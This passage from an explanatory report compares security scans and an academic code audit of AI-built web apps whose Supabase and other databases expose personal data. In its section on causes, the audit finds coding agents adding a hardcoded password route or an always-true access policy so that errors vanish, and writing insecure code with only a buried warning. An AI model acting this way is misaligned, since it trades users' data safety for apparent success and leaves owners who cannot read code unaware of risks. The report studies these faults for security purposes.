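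The case also shows that Stamos's design depends on someone writing the check correctly. A server with the same reversed check would have narrowed what the same strangers could request, but it would still have let them in.

Under Albergotti's proposal, the owner would probably have been liable, since the app was serving real users and kept its records in an outside database. Liability would have come too late to protect the students, who chose neither the platform nor its settings. The sandbox would have protected them only if it had kept real records out of the app until someone had tested the access rules.

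## What later scans found

Khan's report covered a single app, but over the following months four security companies and a group of researchers each tested apps in bulk, as Palmer and Low had done with Lovable's showcase. The share of apps they found faulty ranged from about 1% to 98%, largely because they counted different things.

### Records open to strangers

Crissy Field, a Hamburg software, consulting and data security research firm, ran the largest scan of Lovable apps. It worked with Handelsblatt, which published the results in early November 2026. Cornelißen reports that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that stored data in Supabase. As soon as the page opened, 24,664 of those sent database records to visitors who had not logged in.

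Crissy Field received records from 71% of the Supabase apps, but these were not necessarily leaks, because some records, such as a shop's product list, are meant to be public. It therefore looked for signs of personal data, and used the public key that each page supplies to request more records. It found email addresses on 7,403 sites, or 30% of those that sent records.

*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that a classifier with an 85% confidence threshold flagged about 4,000 sites as exposing sensitive data. Ganglani describes these sites as 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but that percentage matches their share of the 24,664 sites that sent records. They make up about 11% of all 34,545 Supabase apps. Palmer and Low's 10.3% is a share of every app in the showcase, including those without a database, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether Lovable apps have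 become safer.

The data in the worst cases was almost certainly private. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and over 200,000 chat messages. Crissy Field also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. Other apps exposed contracts, invoices, payment data and photos.

Crissy Field warned that the 30% is not a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. It also said that the apps in Common Crawl do not represent all Lovable apps. The archive's crawler follows links, so it is more likely to find a promoted app than an abandoned experiment. But the researchers may have missed a good deal, because they did not download whole databases and skipped the built-in database that Lovable introduced in late 2025. The firm has a commercial interest in a large number, since it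 sells security reviews and recommends one before an app receives customer data, but it published these caveats anyway.

Crissy Field did not say which access control faults it had found, to avoid giving attackers instructions, so its results do not show how many apps had RLS off and how many had a policy that let everyone in. The projects date from December 2025 to September 2026. During that period Lovable made its Quick scan automatic and Supabase began closing new tables by default, but the combined total cannot show whether either change helped.

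In September 2026, UpGuard, which sells cyber-risk monitoring, tested Supabase sites, whether or not AI had built them. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* explains that UpGuard found the sites through BuiltWith, which records the technology that websites use, and Google's data on sites that Chrome users visit. This produced about 300,000 domains. Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) describes how the team used each site's public key to request a table called "users". If that table didn't exist, the reply sometimes named another table.

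UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, or about one for every 18 domains. Its test targeted private records more closely than a count of everything a page sends would, because few owners would store a product list in a table called "users". But it could miss a database that stored its customers under another name.

Abbi Labs writes that 9,104 of the databases held personal data. Antipov is more careful, explaining that UpGuard mostly judged this from table structures and field names. A table with an email address field may be empty or contain only test entries.

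UpGuard looked more closely at several databases and found real records in them. A service for creators of adult content exposed 65,467 users' records, including dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment details, along with more than 100,000 private messages. A service for one-time login codes exposed over 100,000 text messages, some of them ordinary conversations between people unconnected to the service. Another database, linked to an African country's consular service, exposed the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people. A company helping people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords in plain text. UpGuard notified the owners of the apps where it had confirmed a serious exposure.

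### Apps published without a login

The Israeli cybersecurity firm Red Access found a different fault in May 2026. Many of the apps it reported had no login, so anyone who opened the page could see the material without finding a key or querying a database.

Suppose Ana's employer builds a tool that lets managers read every employee's notes, then publishes it at a public address without a login. A server fetches the notes with a secret key and puts them on the page, so a stranger can read them all even if the table's RLS policies are perfect. A scan of the database would find nothing wrong, since only the owner knows that the page was meant for managers. To fix this, the owner has to make the app private or add a login, and then decide what each person who logs in may see.

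Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, a web hosting service. Axios reported that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites a different account by the technology site Slashdot, in which more than 5,000 apps had no authentication and roughly 2,000 of those revealed private information. TheRouter's *AI-Coded Apps from Lovable, Replit, Base44 Expose Corporate Data on Open Web* puts the sensitive share at about 40%, which also comes to about 2,000.

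The accounts are compatible if 5,000 open apps looked as if they might expose sensitive information and 2,000 were confirmed to do so. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* supports this reading, since it describes the information in the 5,000 as "potentially sensitive". If so, 2,000 is the better count of confirmed exposures. Dividing either number by 380,000 doesn't give a useful failure rate, because many of those assets were presumably ordinary websites meant to be public.

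The exposed material included hospital work schedules with doctors' personal details, customers' conversations with shop chatbots, and shipping companies' cargo records. According to eWeek, many users had put internal tools online without realising the public could access them.

### What counts as a flaw

Symbiotic Security, which sells security tools to developers, reported the highest figure in *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026). It crawled 65,643 web addresses and scanned the 1,072 Supabase apps it found. All but 26 had at least one flaw.

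Not every flaw exposes data. Abbi Labs' sample report lists a missing Content-Security-Policy, which restricts the scripts a browser may run on a page. Leaving it out weakens the page's defences but does not in itself expose customer records. Of the 1,072 apps Symbiotic Security scanned, 16% had a critical flaw, but only 39 had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full. The same scan can therefore support a claim that nearly all vibe-coded apps are insecure, or that less than 4% leave whole tables open.

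Symbiotic Security also reports that anyone could delete records on 172 of the sites. That is more than four times the number with fully readable tables, which is odd, because a table open to deletion is usually open to reading too. Testing this by deleting other people's records would be irresponsible, so a scanner has to infer the answer from the database's replies. But when RLS blocks a deletion, Postgres normally returns no error, so a scanner that treated the lack of an error as permission would count protected tables as open. If Symbiotic Security's scanner worked this way, both the 172 and the 16% that depends on it are too high.

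The results also depend on which sites are sampled. Cornelißen reports that Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites in May 2026 and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open, a far higher rate than UpGuard found.

The most thorough check is a code audit by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. None of the three sells scans, although one works for Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot was one of the auditing tools. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects with traces of Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They kept projects where the AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all later work, measured both in changes and in lines of code. Of the 9,041 projects left, 984 were web apps that people could reach online, and the researchers audited a random 200 of those.

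Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined the code of every app and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates. After the researchers merged the duplicates, another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw and tried to confirm it by sending a harmless request to the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining reports and kept only those that both considered exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 apps (91.0%). Two outside researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing these results and found nothing that the first audit had missed.

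The 91.0% figure is much better supported than Symbiotic Security's 98%, because people confirmed each flaw. But it covers many kinds of fault, including poor logging and outdated packages. Access control failures, the category closest to the problem Palmer disclosed, appeared in 64% of the apps. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

Stamos advised putting a server between users and the database, but in the audit Deng and colleagues found 77% of the access control failures in code that runs on the server.

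### How the faults get in

Deng and colleagues read the code and history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into three classes. The largest, which they call knowledge defects, accounts for 63% of the vulnerabilities. In most of these cases the app needed a protection that the user had not asked for, such as a permission check on the server, and the AI left it out. Sometimes the AI relied on the user to do something the user did not know about. One app exported its database as backup files that the owner needed to keep out of the public code repository, but the owner published them.

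Objective defects, at 23%, arose when the AI prioritized a working demonstration over security. When one app had trouble with Supabase's login, the AI added a second login route with a fixed username and password in the code. The always-true policy that refills Ana's blank list is a similar fix. Because these fixes make the error disappear, the user has no reason to ask how they work.

The remaining 13.5% were memory defects, in which the AI did not carry a protection through the whole project. In one app, it added a key check to the new endpoints but left 11 older ones without it. In another, it wrote a note to add password verification later but never added it, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

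The researchers then tested whether different instructions would have helped. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline was a short request, like one a non-expert might write, to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model. Each variation changed one thing, and every task was run three times under each, for 210 runs per row.

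| Change from the starting point | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asked for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Used a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Wrote a detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

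The most effective prompt was one that a person with no technical knowledge could add. The most expert-sounding request produced the worst result, which Deng and colleagues think happened because the technical detail led the agent to follow the specification literally and rely less on its own judgment about security. Asking the agent to review its work made almost no difference, and neither did switching from the mid-range model to the stronger one.

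These percentages do not predict how often an ordinary request will go wrong, because the researchers chose tasks on which an AI had already failed. They also checked only whether the original flaw came back, not whether the agent introduced a new one. But all the rows use the same 70 tasks, so the large differences between rows are informative.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent recognised the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. A programmer might act on such a comment, but a vibe coder will probably never see it. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk stop the agent from finishing the task.

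### AI or inexperience

The same design exposed user data before the term "vibe coding" existed. Google's Firebase, like Supabase, lets an app's pages access its database directly and relies on rules to keep strangers out. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes how researchers scanned Firebase apps and found more than 124 million unprotected records across 900 of them. The records included 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords, many in plain text. Willison was not surprised, and wrote that many development teams make mistakes with these rules.

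So the fault does not require AI or a founder who cannot program. But the Firebase scan does not show whether AI makes it more common, because a count of 900 failures does not indicate how many similar apps were secure.

Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents for the open databases it found. Antipov says only that AI-assisted projects were among them. Antipov's weaker claim is safer. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, so most of the new open databases would be theirs even if they made mistakes at the same rate as people.

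A fair test would compare AI-written and human-written apps of the same kind on the same database service. Comparing AI-built apps with start-ups in general would be unfair, because a start-up whose visitors never query the database directly cannot have this fault, even if its programmers are careless. Deng and colleagues also had no group of human-written apps. They print industry figures beside their own but say the two should not be compared directly.

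AI agents, like other outside tools, can make the fault more likely by creating tables through routes that bypass the protections in Supabase's dashboard. Antipov explains that RLS is on by default when someone creates a table by hand in the dashboard, and that Supabase warns the owner about unprotected tables. A beginner who uses the dashboard may therefore end up with a safer table than one who asks an AI to create it.

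Inexperience matters most after the AI has written the code. The replay experiment measured the agent's code before the review it would normally get in professional work. An expert who wrote the detailed technical request might get a worse first draft than a beginner but still publish a safer app. The evidence is consistent with a design that makes mistakes easy, AI that produces many more apps with that design, and owners who cannot catch the mistakes. How much each contributes is unknown.

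### Exposure and misuse

Like Palmer and Low's scan, the later ones could not show whether anyone had stolen the data. Cornelißen and Antipov describe only researchers reading it. Handelsblatt said that data thieves could have used the weakness in Lovable apps for at least a year, which does not establish that any did. Among the cases from 2025 and 2026, the clearest example of outsiders doing real damage is the attack on EnrichLead, which was not a Lovable app.

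The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring. Someone who copies an open table uses the same public key as the app's ordinary visitors, so the owner may notice nothing. To detect the copying later, the owner would need request logs and someone able to interpret them. The copying also takes little skill. Ganglani quotes a researcher who wrote that the Crissy Field team used no advanced hacking techniques and that anyone with a moderate understanding of the web could reproduce the results.

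Owners often leave a fault unfixed after being told about it. After the Firebase scan, the researchers emailed the affected sites, and only 24% of those that received the message fixed the problem, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google Firebase websites might have leaked data online*. One percent wrote back. Owners in the European Union may have a legal duty to act even if they find no sign of theft. Cornelißen notes that leaving personal data accessible can count as a reportable breach under the EU's data protection law, which gives the owner 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authorities.
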